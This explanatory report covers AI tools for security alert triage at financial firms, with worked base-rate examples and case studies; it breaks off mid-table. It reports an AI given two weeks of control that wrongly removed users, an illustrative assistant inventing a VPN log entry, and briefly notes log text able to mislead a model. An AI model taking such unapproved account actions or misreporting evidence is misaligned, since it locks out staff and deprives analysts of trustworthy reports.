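# AI in security operations at financial institutions: alert triage, scenario planning and human review

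## Security alerts, AI assistants and how errors get through

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Banks, insurers and other financial firms either run their own SOC or pay an outside company for one. The daily work starts from alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some activity may be an attack. Most alerts turn out to have a harmless cause. Firms have long used software to sort alerts, and more recently they have added large language models (LLMs), AI models that produce text by predicting it from patterns in their training data and input. These models summarise and investigate alerts, and sometimes act on them.

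The reason is mostly workload. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) repeats a figure that labour takes 80% of a SOC's budget. Industry estimates of unfilled security jobs worldwide range from 1.8 to 4 million. These numbers are second-hand and none is specific to finance, but nearly everyone who writes about SOCs describes teams with more alerts than they have time to review.

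### One alert, from detection to containment

In an invented example, an employee in a bank's payments department logs in from the London office at 08:40. At 09:05, somebody logs in to the same account from an internet address in Singapore.

Each login is an event, which NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency, defines as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. The bank's systems record both logins and send the records to the SIEM (security information and event management), the system that collects logs and lets analysts search them. If two logins to one account come from places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time, one of the SIEM's detection rules fires and it sends an alert to the SOC. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) uses a check of this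 kind with a threshold of 500 miles. There are too many events for people to read, so NIST advises organisations to use technology to filter them down to a subset that people can read, and an attack that matches no rule never becomes an alert.

The next step is triage, the first decision on whether to close an alert as harmless or escalate it for investigation. This job usually falls to tier-1 analysts, the most junior staff. Tier 2 investigates what they escalate, and tier 3 handles major incidents and looks for attackers the rules have missed. In this case there is an obvious innocent explanation, which is that the bank's virtual private network (VPN) may have routed the employee's connection through Singapore. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, call this a benign trigger, meaning that the rule matched correctly but the activity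 is legitimate in that particular company, which can only be established from local context. Wei and colleagues separate such cases from alerts caused by a badly written rule or faulty data. Here all of them count as false positives, meaning harmless activity that a tool has flagged as an attack. The distinction still has some practical use, because rewriting a bad rule removes its false alarms, while a benign trigger like this one will recur for as long as people use VPNs.

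The two possible mistakes at triage have very different consequences. Escalating a harmless alert wastes an investigator's time. Closing a real attack as harmless is a false negative, and Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may get no further review, so the attack continues.

Suppose the analyst escalates the alert. A tier-2 investigator searches the SIEM and finds no VPN session for the employee that morning. At 09:11 somebody using the account registered a new phone to receive its login codes, and at 09:20 the same person opened a folder of payment instructions. The password was most likely stolen. The investigator now has to work out the order of events, which machines and accounts were involved, and how the attacker got in. NIST also recommends searching other possible targets for the same traces, because a team that skips this step may underestimate the incident and leave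 the attacker active elsewhere.

Containment stops an attack from spreading. Here it could mean disabling the account, ending its open sessions or isolating a machine. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software can cut a laptop off from the network, and a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform can run a prepared sequence of such steps. NIST suggests that firms consider automating some containment, provided that staff can also choose and perform actions by hand. Containment can also do damage. If the stolen account is used to release the afternoon's payments, disabling it stops those payments.

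### Where AI enters

The first tools were classifiers, models that give each alert a score or a category. A classifier attached to the SIEM might give the Singapore login 80 out of 100 and move it up the queue. A classifier puts every alert through the same procedure. Tsegai and colleagues note that older automated systems may draw on a lot of context, but they do not decide what else to look up when the evidence is insufficient.

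An LLM assistant can turn an alert's codes and fields into a readable paragraph. It can also take a question, such as whether this employee has ever logged in from Singapore, and write the SIEM search that answers it. Developers often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model retrieves passages from a store of documents before answering. Habibzadeh and colleagues say this helps reduce invented answers and gaps in specialist knowledge.

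An agent is an AI system that takes several steps on its own. In CORTEX, which researchers at George Mason University built with staff of the security vendor Fluency Security, one agent reads the alert and picks a line of enquiry. Other agents query the SIEM and the records of users and machines, and a final agent writes a report of the findings. If any line of enquiry points to an attack, the system escalates the alert. CORTEX took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 28 seconds for a single model that read the alert and looked nothing up. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a more tightly scripted workflow in which several LLMs query the logs and add context. Other agents also carry out containment.

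More capable tools bring new kinds of error. A classifier can give a bad score, but an LLM can also make up a log entry. An agent with permission to disable accounts can act on either error and cause an outage before anyone has read the output.

### Why most flagged alerts are false alarms

Suppose a bank's SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real attacks. A triage tool flags 95% of the real attacks and 2% of the other alerts, and closes everything it does not flag. These figures, and those calculated from them below, are illustrative.

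| Illustrative day | Tool flags | Tool closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless alerts | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |
| Total | 209.3 | 9,790.7 | 10,000 |

The tool flags about 209 alerts a day, of which only 9.5 are real attacks. Its precision, the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks, is 9.5 ÷ 209.3, or 4.5%. It also closes the alert for one real attack every two days, on average.

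The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Let *p* be the share of all alerts that are real (the base rate), *d* the share of real attacks that the tool catches, and *f* the share of harmless alerts that it wrongly flags. Then

precision = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* = 0.001, *d* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.02, this gives 0.045 again, or 4.5%. Precision is low mainly because of wrong flags, rather than the 5% of attacks that the tool misses. Catching every attack would raise precision only to 4.8%, while cutting the rate of wrong flags from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 32%.

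Axelsson (1999) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for the sick and the healthy alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, which is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson then imagined a small computer site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to limit false alarms to about one record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, precision falls to about 2%. Axelsson thought nobody would care about the alarms at that point, but the paper did not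 test this.

Accuracy, the share of all alerts that a tool sorts correctly, almost completely hides the problem. The tool in the example is 98.0% accurate. A tool that closed every alert would be correct on 9,990 out of 10,000, making it 99.9% accurate, but it would miss every attack.

Precision is more informative, but it does not carry over from one setting to another. Tsegai and colleagues tested agents on a sample of 225 attack-related and 1,022 benign alerts, so 18% were attack-related. On that mix, the tool in the example, unchanged, would reach a precision of 91%. A bank that bought it because of that figure would get a precision of 4.5% in its own queue.

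The same arithmetic limits what human review can do. At 15 minutes each, the 209 flagged alerts take about 52 working hours a day, compared with 2,500 hours for all 10,000, and nearly all of that time goes to false alarms. Checking the closed alerts is harder, because only about one in 19,600 is a missed attack. A reviewer who reopened 100 of them at random every day would find a missed attack about once every 196 days, and in that time the tool would have closed about 98 attacks.

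It is unclear how closely this resembles a real SOC. Wei and colleagues cite false-positive rates approaching 99% from a qualitative study of analysts' perspectives and 40–45% from industry publications. The two sources may well treat benign triggers differently. At the lower rate, more than half of all alerts would be real, and the base-rate problem would mostly go away.

### Four errors on the same alert

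In the Singapore login example, the bank now has an LLM assistant that summarises each alert, recommends whether to close or escalate it, and displays a classifier's score beside the recommendation.

The assistant's summary lists a VPN session that began at 09:03 and ran through Singapore, but the SIEM has no such entry. This is a hallucination, output presented as fact without support in the evidence the system had. The invented session looks just like the real entries around it and, if real, would make the alert harmless. An analyst can expose it by searching for the entry. Bad reasoning, in which every entry is real but the conclusion is wrong, needs a different check. For example, Tsegai and colleagues observed agents closing attack alerts because their searches came back empty.

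Overreliance is the human error of accepting AI output more often, or with less checking, than its reliability warrants. For example, the assistant wrongly recommends closing an alert, and the analyst clicks "close" without reading the summary or opening a log. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes overreliance as typically unintentional and traces it to trust or expectations that do not fit the system. Because the definition depends on reliability, the same click could be reasonable for a type of alert on which the tool had proved almost never wrong. Researchers call the opposite failure disuse, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause it. Both failures could occur in one team in the worked example, because analysts may stop believing the flags after about 200 false alarms a day and stop checking closures after thousands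 of correct ones.

Now suppose the analyst does look at the log, which shows the new phone registered at 09:11 from the Singapore address. The analyst assumes that the assistant must have taken this into account and closes the alert as recommended. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. Unlike in the previous case, the analyst saw the evidence but gave it too little weight. Automation bias overlaps with overreliance, and researchers often name it as one of the mechanisms behind overreliance. The law does not clearly separate the two either. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) quotes Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, which describes automation bias as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced by an AI system".

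Automation bias can also occur when a system gives no alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recounts findings from aviation and monitoring tasks, where people acted on wrong advice from automated systems and also overlooked problems that the systems had failed to flag. Psychologists call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. Closing the Singapore alert on the assistant's recommendation is an error of commission, even though it results in a missed attack. Never looking at the account because no tool had flagged it would be an error of omission.

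Misinterpretation means drawing a wrong conclusion from correct output. The classifier worked as designed when it gave this alert a score of 80, ranking it above most others, but the analyst reads the score as an 80% chance of an attack. On the figures above, if the tool flags everything that scores 80 or more, the average chance for a flagged alert is 4.5%. A risk score need not be a probability, but it is easy to mistake for one when the scale runs to 100. Wei and colleagues use risk scores with a threshold of 1,000, which no one would read as a percentage. On this alert the misreading helps, because it pushes the analyst to escalate a real attack. Over a month it probably does harm, since an analyst who expects eight real attacks in ten and finds one in twenty-two will start to ignore the score. A better model would not fix this, but a note on the screen explaining what the score means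 might.

### Human approval and human monitoring

Firms usually address these worries by keeping a person in charge. This can mean human approval, where the system takes an action only after a person authorises it, or human monitoring, where the system acts by itself and a person can stop or reverse what it has done.

Suppose the tool detects the new phone at 09:12 and determines that the account should be disabled. Under approval, it sends a request and waits, so an attacker would keep access until somebody answers. Under monitoring, it disables the account at once and notifies the analyst, who can restore it. The arrangements differ in whether the action takes effect when nobody responds. If the VPN turns out to explain the login, approval has taken up a few minutes of the analyst's attention, while monitoring has locked an innocent employee out of the payments system.

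Mohsin and colleagues place approval and monitoring on a scale of five levels of autonomy, modelled on the one for self-driving cars. At Level 0, analysts do everything by hand. At Level 1, the AI scores alerts and the analyst decides. Level 2 is approval, where a SOAR platform prepares to isolate a machine but waits for confirmation if a critical server or privileged account is involved. Level 3 is monitoring, where agents delete phishing emails, block addresses and isolate machines, and analysts review their work periodically. At Level 4, people only audit and set policy. Approval is usually called "human in the loop" and monitoring "human on the loop", but writers apply these labels loosely. In this framework, for example, the Level 3 heading is "Human-in-the-Loop", but the text describes a human on the loop.

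The framework also puts the relationship into equations. Human involvement is *H* = 1 − *A*, where *A* is autonomy, and

*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

Here *C* is the complexity of the task, *R* its risk and *T* the trust analysts place in the system, each between 0 and 1, and the λs are weights. Complexity and risk lower the autonomy a system should have, and trust raises it. Taken literally, the formula gives a system complete autonomy whenever trust is complete, however risky the task. It also has no term for attention, so a person who approves every request without reading it counts the same as one who checks the logs.

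*Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, Australian government guidance from 2026, calls for human approval of any action that is high-impact or changes the state of a system. It would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. The reversibility condition is hard to apply. An analyst can re-enable a disabled account in seconds, but cannot undo a payment deadline missed in the meantime. The guidance also lists "oversight fatigue" as a risk, and requiring human approval generates more review requests than other forms of oversight.

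Both controls apply to actions, including closing an alert, which is easy to overlook. A bank may require approval before a tool acts on any account and still let the same tool close 9,790 alerts a day with no one monitoring it. Based on the figures above, the missed attacks are among those closed alerts.

### Planning for attacks that have not happened

SOC staff also help with resilience scenario planning, which means working out how a severe but plausible disruption would unfold to test whether the firm could keep its services running. A bank might start with the stolen password from the example and suppose that the attacker reaches the system that releases payments, the bank shuts that system down to contain the attack, and restoring it takes three days. The planners then ask whether salaries and mortgage payments would still arrive, and by what other route. Financial supervisors have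 their own rules on such tests.

The security team takes part in scenario planning because it knows which first moves by an attacker are realistic, how long an intruder could go unnoticed and what containment would shut down. It would also work alongside the continuity planners in a real incident. NIST advises firms to start their business continuity and disaster recovery plans during an incident if needed, and to check that essential services are restored in the right order. LLMs can draft scenarios as well as summarise alerts, but an invented detail is harder to catch in a scenario than in an alert summary because no log exists for an attack that has not happened. A reviewer can check only the draft's assumptions about the firm's systems and how attackers behave.

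## AI assistants in use at a lender and a global bank

Two security engineers, Ankit Gupta of the auto lender Exeter Finance and Shilpi Mittal of the food company Tyson Foods, built LLM assistants for their companies' SOCs. They spoke about them in March 2026 at the RSAC Conference, a security industry event in San Francisco. OODA Loop's *AI in the SOC* (2026), a short news brief, reports that both firms ran six-month trials. Gupta and Mittal concluded that the assistants should gather evidence and write drafts but not make decisions. Standard Chartered, an international bank, does let its AI resolve some low-risk cases automatically.

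### Gathering the evidence

The assistants helped most with summarising alerts, collecting relevant records and drafting the first messages about an incident, according to American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026). Gupta and Mittal called collecting the records "evidence stitching". An analyst who receives the Singapore login alert may have to look up logins in one tool, VPN sessions in another and the state of the laptop in a third, then copy the results into the case file. The usual number of tools is five to seven, according to American Banker. The assistant compiles the records into a draft with a consistent structure, links it to the evidence and suggests what to search for next.

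For the Singapore alert, the draft might list the two logins, note that a search found no VPN session and suggest checking for recent changes to the account's login methods. The analyst would run that check and find the new phone. The assistant would not have decided anything by then, but the analyst would have found the most important evidence without opening half a dozen tools.

It is hard to tell how much time this saves. Common Nexus (2026), which sells governance assessments, puts the saving at 10 to 15 hours of documentation a week for each analyst, but it summarised the talk from a report by the news site Dark Reading. If the figure is right, analysts must have been spending at least a quarter to three eighths of a 40-hour week on documentation before the trial.

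Limiting the AI to this kind of work is common. Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven’t reached* (2026) covers a report by Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud and Oliver Rochford of Aunoo AI, who drew on more than 30 vendor briefings, public comments by practitioners and interviews with people who run these tools. They found that most teams using AI had it add context to alerts, summarise investigations and draft reports, while analysts kept the decisions. Teams often did not go on to use it for riskier work, which Chuvakin and Rochford call "pilot purgatory". Several teams also told them that a general-purpose LLM with access to internal documents did better than vendor products that had no information about the company. This is plausible, since an analyst also needs local knowledge to recognise a benign trigger.

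### "No gate, no action"

Gupta and Mittal's first rule was "no gate, no action". By default, their assistants could look things up but not change anything, and an analyst had to approve any response to an attack. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that researches software security, also recommends human approval for privileged operations, and financial industry bodies have written guidance on AI controls.

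Keeping the assistant read-only prevents its mistakes from directly causing an outage. If it mistakes a VPN login for a stolen password, it can only recommend disabling the account, so the analyst has a chance to find the VPN session first. The restriction does not protect against overreliance, because the employee still loses access if the analyst approves the recommendation without checking.

Read-only design also does little about false negatives. When an assistant wrongly describes a real attack as harmless, there is no response for the gate to block. The design therefore protects the bank's systems much better from the assistant than from an attacker it has misjudged.

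### "No citations, no trust"

The second rule, "no citations, no trust", required the model to support every claim with specific evidence. Gupta said this was meant to make the work auditable and build analysts' confidence. The rule mainly addresses hallucination. If an assistant invents a VPN session, it has no record to link to, or it links to one that does not exist, and the analyst can see this in seconds.

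However, a citation shows only that a record exists. The record may have nothing to do with the claim, or the claim may be true and still not justify the conclusion. Suppose the assistant recommends closing the Singapore alert, and that somebody logged in to the account again at 09:18 with a code sent to the new phone. Each row below gives a reason the assistant might offer.

| Claim in the summary | Evidence cited | Does it exist? | Does it justify closing the alert? |
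|---|---|---|---|
| The employee was on the VPN at 09:03 | A session number that matches nothing in the SIEM | No | No |
| The employee's VPN runs through Singapore | A VPN session from the previous Thursday | Yes | No, because it was a different day |
| The 09:18 login passed the code check | The record of that login | Yes | No, because the code went to a phone registered at 09:11 |
| The account shows no other unusual activity | A search covering 08:00 to 09:10 | Yes | No, because the search stopped a minute too early |

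Software could fill in the "does it exist?" column by looking up each record, but the last column requires somebody to read the record and know what else happened on the account. The 09:18 login is the hardest case because the claim and the citation are both correct. Only the inference is wrong, and the evidence against it is in a record the summary does not mention. An analyst would not find the error by clicking the links, because they all work.

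The assistant can support its claim that there was no other unusual activity only by citing a search, because no log entry records that something did not happen. That search can miss activity outside its terms or time range. A firm could make such claims easier to check by having the assistant display the exact search beside them, but the analyst would still have to notice that the search ended too early, at 09:10.

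Text in logs and support tickets can also mislead a model, so Gupta and Mittal treated it as untrusted. Citations do little to prevent this because the misleading text is in a real record, but the read-only restriction keeps the model from acting on it. The engineers ran continuous automated scoring and simulated attacks to check whether the assistant would leak data or use its tools unsafely. Gupta also recommended version control, as for any other production software.

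### Two weeks of full control

Gupta and Mittal said the model created new incidents when the teams asked it to decide or act on alerts. Common Nexus gives the only concrete example, in which the financial firm let the AI run its security operations center for two weeks and it wrongly removed users from the system. At a lender, that could leave loan officers unable to open their customers' files until somebody restores their accounts.

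The published accounts omit how many people lost access, for how long, and what the AI had seen. The AI may have invented evidence, reasoned badly from real evidence, or mistaken a benign trigger for an attack. The approval rule would have given an analyst a chance to stop the removals in any of these cases. The citation rule would have helped mainly if the AI had invented evidence.

Common Nexus is a weak source for this because its digest recommends the story for the company's own sales conversations. The sources also disagree about which firm did what. OODA Loop, which relied on the same Dark Reading report, places Gupta at the food company and Mittal at the financial one, while American Banker reports the reverse. Common Nexus attributes the improvements to the food manufacturer and the wrongful removals to the financial firm, but these could also be reversed if the mix-up began in the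 Dark Reading report. American Banker gives the two presenters' results together. It is therefore unclear whether any of the measured improvement took place at a lender.

### What the pilot figures measure

Gupta and Mittal reported that the mean time to detect a threat fell by 36%, the mean time to respond by 22% and false positives by 16 points. Common Nexus gives the reduction in detection time as 26–36%, so 36% may be the best result rather than the typical one.

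Time to detect usually runs from the start of an attack until the defenders notice it. An assistant that begins work when an alert arrives can only shorten the time between the alert and an analyst recognising the attack. If the attacker in the Singapore example stole the password three weeks before using it, saving half an hour at triage would make almost no difference to the total. The 36% was probably measured from the alert, or else the teams changed something besides the assistant.

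The change in response time is easier to attribute to the assistant, because an analyst with a complete case file can start containment sooner. The benefit of a 22% reduction also depends on the starting point. It would shorten a nine-hour response to about seven hours, or a nine-minute response to about seven minutes, and the second might stop an attacker before the first payment leaves.

The false-positive figure is the most ambiguous. It could refer to the share of harmless alerts that the team wrongly escalated, in which case that share must have started at 16% or more. It could also refer to the share of escalated alerts that turned out to be harmless. In the illustrative queue used earlier, where a tool flagged about 200 harmless alerts and 9.5 real attacks a day, this second share is 95.5%, and a 16-point drop would bring it to 79.5%. Analysts could produce about the same drop by correctly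 dismissing 163 false alarms and keeping every real attack, or by dismissing 181 false alarms and almost half of the real attacks, which would leave 19 false alarms and 5 attacks.

The accounts of the talk do not include a count of missed attacks, which would settle the matter, or mention a control group, such as analysts who worked on similar alerts without the assistant. In six months, a SOC may rewrite its noisiest detection rules, its new staff will gain experience, and the mix of attacks can change. Each of these could affect all three figures. The presenters also reported that analysts came to like the tools more over time, but analysts would probably welcome an end to copying and pasting even if some of the summaries were wrong.

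None of the pilot figures is as specific as Chuvakin wants vendors' claims to be. He told Help Net Security that "50% faster investigations" could mean almost anything without a baseline, the conditions and the method of measurement. He would prefer a claim that a buyer could test, such as a mean time to verdict of seven minutes for account hijacking in Amazon's cloud. In fairness to Gupta and Mittal, they were giving a 40-minute conference talk, not publishing a trial. Their main advice, to keep the assistant away from decisions, also goes against the usual sales pitch.

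### Standard Chartered's scoring and triage

Standard Chartered describes its system in a case study for the World Economic Forum's *Empowering Defenders* (2026), a white paper that the consultancy KPMG helped to produce. The bank faced more alerts and more complex investigations, and it was under pressure to handle them faster and more consistently, with records that auditors could follow. It built AI into several stages of the work.

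Machine learning models and LLMs first score the risk of each alert, prioritize alerts and cases, and add context about the users, applications and threats involved. Automated triage then classifies events and removes duplicates before the system opens a case. An LLM then writes a short summary of the case and drafts messages, while an assistant in the analyst's console finds similar past cases and suggests next steps. The bank says this assistant operates under "a strict human-in-the-loop model". The bank introduced the system in stages and kept a kill switch.

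Standard Chartered's system resembles the assistants at Exeter Finance and Tyson Foods up to the point of making suggestions, but it also resolves low-risk, repetitive cases automatically, within thresholds that the bank has set. People choose these thresholds in advance but do not approve each closure, so "human in the loop" may apply only to the console assistant, or the bank may count setting the thresholds as human involvement. The kill switch does not resolve this, because it prevents further closures but does not reopen cases that the system has already closed wrongly.

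Removing duplicates also affects which alerts get reviewed, so it can hide an attack. Suppose an analyst has closed an alert about the Singapore login because the employee was on the VPN that day. A week later, an attacker logs in to the same account from a different address in Singapore. If the software treats the second alert as a duplicate of the first, no new case opens and nobody looks at it. The case study does not explain how the bank defines a duplicate.

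Standard Chartered reports a 25–35% reduction in manual triage effort and a 20–30% improvement in time-to-triage. Automatic resolution alone could produce both figures. In a hypothetical SOC, 1,000 cases wait an average of 60 minutes for triage and then take 10 minutes each. If the system resolves 300 of them instantly and analysts handle the other 700 as before, manual effort falls from 10,000 minutes to 7,000, or 30%. If those 300 are counted as having no wait, the average wait also falls by 30%, from 60 minutes to 42. Both reductions would be the same even if some of the 300 were real attacks.

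This may not be how the bank achieved its results. The summaries and added context could well have saved time on the remaining cases, as the RSAC speakers found with theirs. An outsider cannot tell the two effects apart because the bank does not report how many cases were resolved automatically or the triage time for the rest. It also does not report a baseline, a control group or any count of missed attacks.

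### ING's data-leak alerts

The Dutch bank ING uses AI for a narrower job, sorting and ranking alerts about possible data leaks. Its data leakage prevention software raises an alert when an email attachment or web upload may contain information that should stay inside the bank. One model sorts related attachments into categories, and a second picks out likely leaks and ranks them. Analysts see the results for browser uploads on a dashboard in near real time. Many of the leaks are probably accidents, such as an employee sending a spreadsheet to the wrong customer, whereas the alerts at Standard Chartered concern attacks.

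ING reports that the system has processed 5 million alerts and raised analyst precision by 20%. The case study does not specify whether this increase is relative or in percentage points. If analysts were previously right about 5% of the alerts they treated as leaks, a relative increase would bring them to 6%, while an increase in percentage points would bring them to 25%. Precision also excludes leaks that the models ranked too low for anyone to examine, and the number of alerts processed measures only volume. An internal survey found that job satisfaction had risen significantly among the analysts who use the system.

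### How far the published cases can be trusted

All 20 case studies in the World Economic Forum paper come from the organisations that built or use the systems, and all 20 describe a success. Some are vaguer than Standard Chartered's; the insurer Allianz, for example, reports a shorter response time but gives no number. The paper advises security chiefs to set criteria for success and for abandoning a pilot before it starts, and to watch for deterioration afterwards. The two banks' case studies do not mention the criteria the banks used.

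Firms with disappointing results have little reason to submit a case study. A broader survey, the SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report, found less favorable results, as reported in The Hacker News' *Only 10% of SOCs Say They’re Getting Excellent Value From AI* (2026). SOCs that don't report excellent value may still find the tools useful, and the survey asked for opinions, so it does not show that the banks' figures are wrong. But it suggests that a firm buying similar tools should not expect the same results.

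Researchers can study these tools with a comparison group. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025) describes a Cloud Security Alliance experiment that compared people investigating alerts with and without AI. A bank could do something similar by randomly assigning part of its alert queue to analysts who work without the assistant.

### What each firm lets the AI decide

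The firms' own descriptions allow a rough comparison.

| Decision | Exeter Finance and Tyson Foods | Standard Chartered | ING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which alerts come first | Not reported | AI ranks them | AI ranks them |
| Whether an alert is a duplicate | Not reported | AI decides | Not reported |
| What to investigate next | AI suggests searches | AI suggests next steps | Not reported |
| Whether to close a case | Analyst decides | AI decides for low-risk, repetitive cases | Analysts handle the alerts |
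| Whether to act on an account or machine | Analyst must approve | AI suggests, under human review | Not reported |

The World Economic Forum paper also has a four-level scale for such comparisons, which IDM's *WEF Report Maps AI's Role in Cybersecurity* summarises. At the lowest level, "assist", AI organises information and people work out the response. At "recommend", people approve actions before they are taken, and at "execute overridable", AI takes reversible actions while people monitor it. At the highest level, "execute independent", AI acts without real-time human involvement, subject to later audits or supervision by other AI agents. According to the paper, the level should depend on how risky and reversible the action is.

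On this scale, the assistants at Exeter Finance and Tyson Foods mostly assist and sometimes recommend, and ING's models are similar. Standard Chartered's system assists and recommends, but its automatic resolutions belong at one of the two "execute" levels. Which one depends on whether an analyst sees a closure in time to reverse it, which the bank does not report. If a closed case was a real attack, reopening it does not undo what the attacker did in the meantime.

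The scale also understates the influence of ranking. ING's models only rank alerts, and analysts could in principle read them all. But if the team has time for only the top 500 of 2,000 alerts on a given day, the ranking in effect closes the other 1,500, even though no policy authorizes the models to close alerts.

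## Closing alerts automatically and counting what is missed

Sophos, a security company that runs SOCs for other organisations, uses a machine-learning model to close some alerts before an analyst sees them. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) describe the system in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*; two of them helped build it as Sophos employees. Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. The paper reports an estimated false-negative rate of 1.36%. These figures combine all of Sophos's customers, with no separate results for financial firms.

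### How AACT decides

AACT predicts what an analyst would do with an alert, based on what analysts did with similar ones. Software first assigns each alert to one of about 4,000 categories, mostly according to the detection rule that fired. The model then receives the share of alerts in that category that analysts investigated over the past day, week and month, both at this customer and across all customers. It also uses the highest investigation rate among the accounts and machines named in the alert. Other inputs include how long ago the category last appeared at this customer and how late in a typical attack the activity would occur.

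AACT would score the Singapore login using the bank's record on similar alerts and on this employee's account, without searching for a VPN session. If analysts had dismissed nearly all such alerts as VPN logins, the score would probably be low, and the new phone would not change it unless it triggered a separate alert.

The model learns to predict whether an analyst will place an alert in an investigation, a case file that goes to the customer with recommended fixes. It is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by earlier trees. It gives each alert a score between 0 and 1, and AACT closes any alert that scores below a threshold.

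Sophos sets the threshold by how many misses it will accept. In a test on 474,034 past alerts, one setting removed 34% of them with a false-negative rate of 1.5%. A threshold of 0.5, the usual default for such models, would have missed about 22% of the alerts that analysts had investigated. The test was harder than live use because it excluded 728,834 alerts from the same period, which AACT had already closed.

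### What the 1.36% measures

Turcotte and colleagues count a false negative when AACT closes an alert that should have gone to an investigation. To estimate the false negative rate in live use, the system sends analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise close. The paper does not state which of two plausible denominators it uses for this rate.

The 1.36% could be a share of all the alerts that deserved investigation, the definition the paper uses when testing AACT on a public dataset. In the six months of training data, 13.5% of alerts went to an investigation. If the same share held for the 3.1 million alerts, AACT wrongly closed about 5,700. The 1.36% could instead be a share of the alerts that AACT closed, which would mean about 25,700 wrong closures.

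The choice of denominator can make a tool look several times better or worse. Tsegai and colleagues report that 99.3% of the alerts dismissed by AIDA, their LLM triage system, were benign. The other 0.7% were seven attack alerts, which made up 3.1% of the 225 attack alerts in the test.

Sophos also puts the misses at fewer than one alert per customer per week, but this does not show which reading is right. A 2026 talk by Labrèche, summarised in Sophos' *A needle in a stack of needles*, implies more than 1,600 customer organisations, and with that many, both readings give fewer than one missed alert per customer per week.

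AACT's sample gives each alert category equal weight so that rare categories are not crowded out, but this can distort the overall miss rate. Suppose one category makes up 90% of closures and has a miss rate of 0.1%, while another makes up 10% and has a miss rate of 5%. The overall rate is 0.59%, but a sample split equally between them would show 2.55%. A firm has to reweight such a sample before quoting an overall rate, and the paper does not describe doing so.

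The rate also covers only the last stage of filtering. Labrèche's talk described two weeks of data passing through a pipeline that ended in a model of the same kind. About 211 million alerts remained after grouping and suppression, but only the 138,917 rated high or critical went to the model, which removed 57,344 of them. Analysts could consult the lower-rated alerts for context, but an attack that produced only medium-severity alerts would not be counted in the rate.

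Analysts can still find an attack when the system misses one of its alerts, because most attacks set off several. Turcotte and colleagues report that, in all but two cases, the incidents behind AACT's misses also produced alerts that it escalated. In an example from the talk, the model gave low scores to two malware alerts, but analysts still found the attack, a password-stealing program, through two other alerts about the same machine. This is a good reason to tolerate some misses, but it doesn't help when an attack sets off only one alert.

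### Copying analysts' mistakes

AACT missed two attacks entirely, and both misses stemmed from alerts that analysts had mislabelled. Customers report most such mistakes, and Sophos corrects them before it next trains the model. However, the live system also uses analysts' latest decisions as inputs within five minutes, so a mistake can affect other alerts long before anyone corrects it.

Suppose the bank has had three impossible-travel alerts since yesterday, and an analyst should have investigated one of them but mistook it for a VPN login. The one-day investigation rate is now zero instead of 33%. If the attacker logs in to a second account later that day, the resulting alert gets a lower score because of that mistake. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts, or to categories on which several analysts agree. Giving more weight to agreement would not help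 when the whole team makes the same mistake.

New types of alert are another weak point. When a customer has never had an alert in a category, AACT sets that category's investigation rate for the customer to zero, the same value it gives a category that analysts always dismiss. The model has to use other inputs, such as the number of earlier alerts, to tell the two apart. Wei and colleagues argue more generally that purely statistical triage models can be brittle when attack patterns are new.

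Closing alerts also removes the evidence that would correct the model. Sophos leaves AACT's own closures out of the training data so that the model does not learn from its own predictions. The held-back sample is therefore the only source of new labels for the kinds of alert AACT closes. Without it, AACT could keep closing a category it had learned to close indefinitely, because no analyst would see an alert that might change the rate. Even with the sample, a miss is counted only if the second analyst recognises it, and an analyst who shares the team's assumption that Singapore means VPN will confirm the error.

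### When the firm changes what it escalates

A model that perfectly copies analysts' past decisions can still fail when analysts change what they escalate. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an internet address that analysts used to escalate as a threat. Once the firm blocks that address at its perimeter, analysts can safely dismiss alerts about it. The opposite change is more dangerous. If a bank decides after a fraud that every login from a new country needs investigation, a tool trained on last year's decisions will keep closing those alerts. AACT would begin to adjust only when one of those alerts appeared in its sample.

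REFINE uses an LLM agent that follows a written set of triage rules, called a skill. The LLM drafts the rules from 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions on them, then revises them by studying its errors. The system accepts a version of the rules only if the agent, following them, escalates every one of those alerts that analysts had escalated. If no version passes, all alerts go to people. Chen and colleagues tested the rules on four types of alert from a large company's SOC, using 150 later alerts of each type. "Threats" in the table are alerts that the company's analysts escalated. The results are averages over three runs.

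| Alert type | Threats in later set | Threats caught, earlier → later | Accuracy, earlier → later |
|---|---|---|---|
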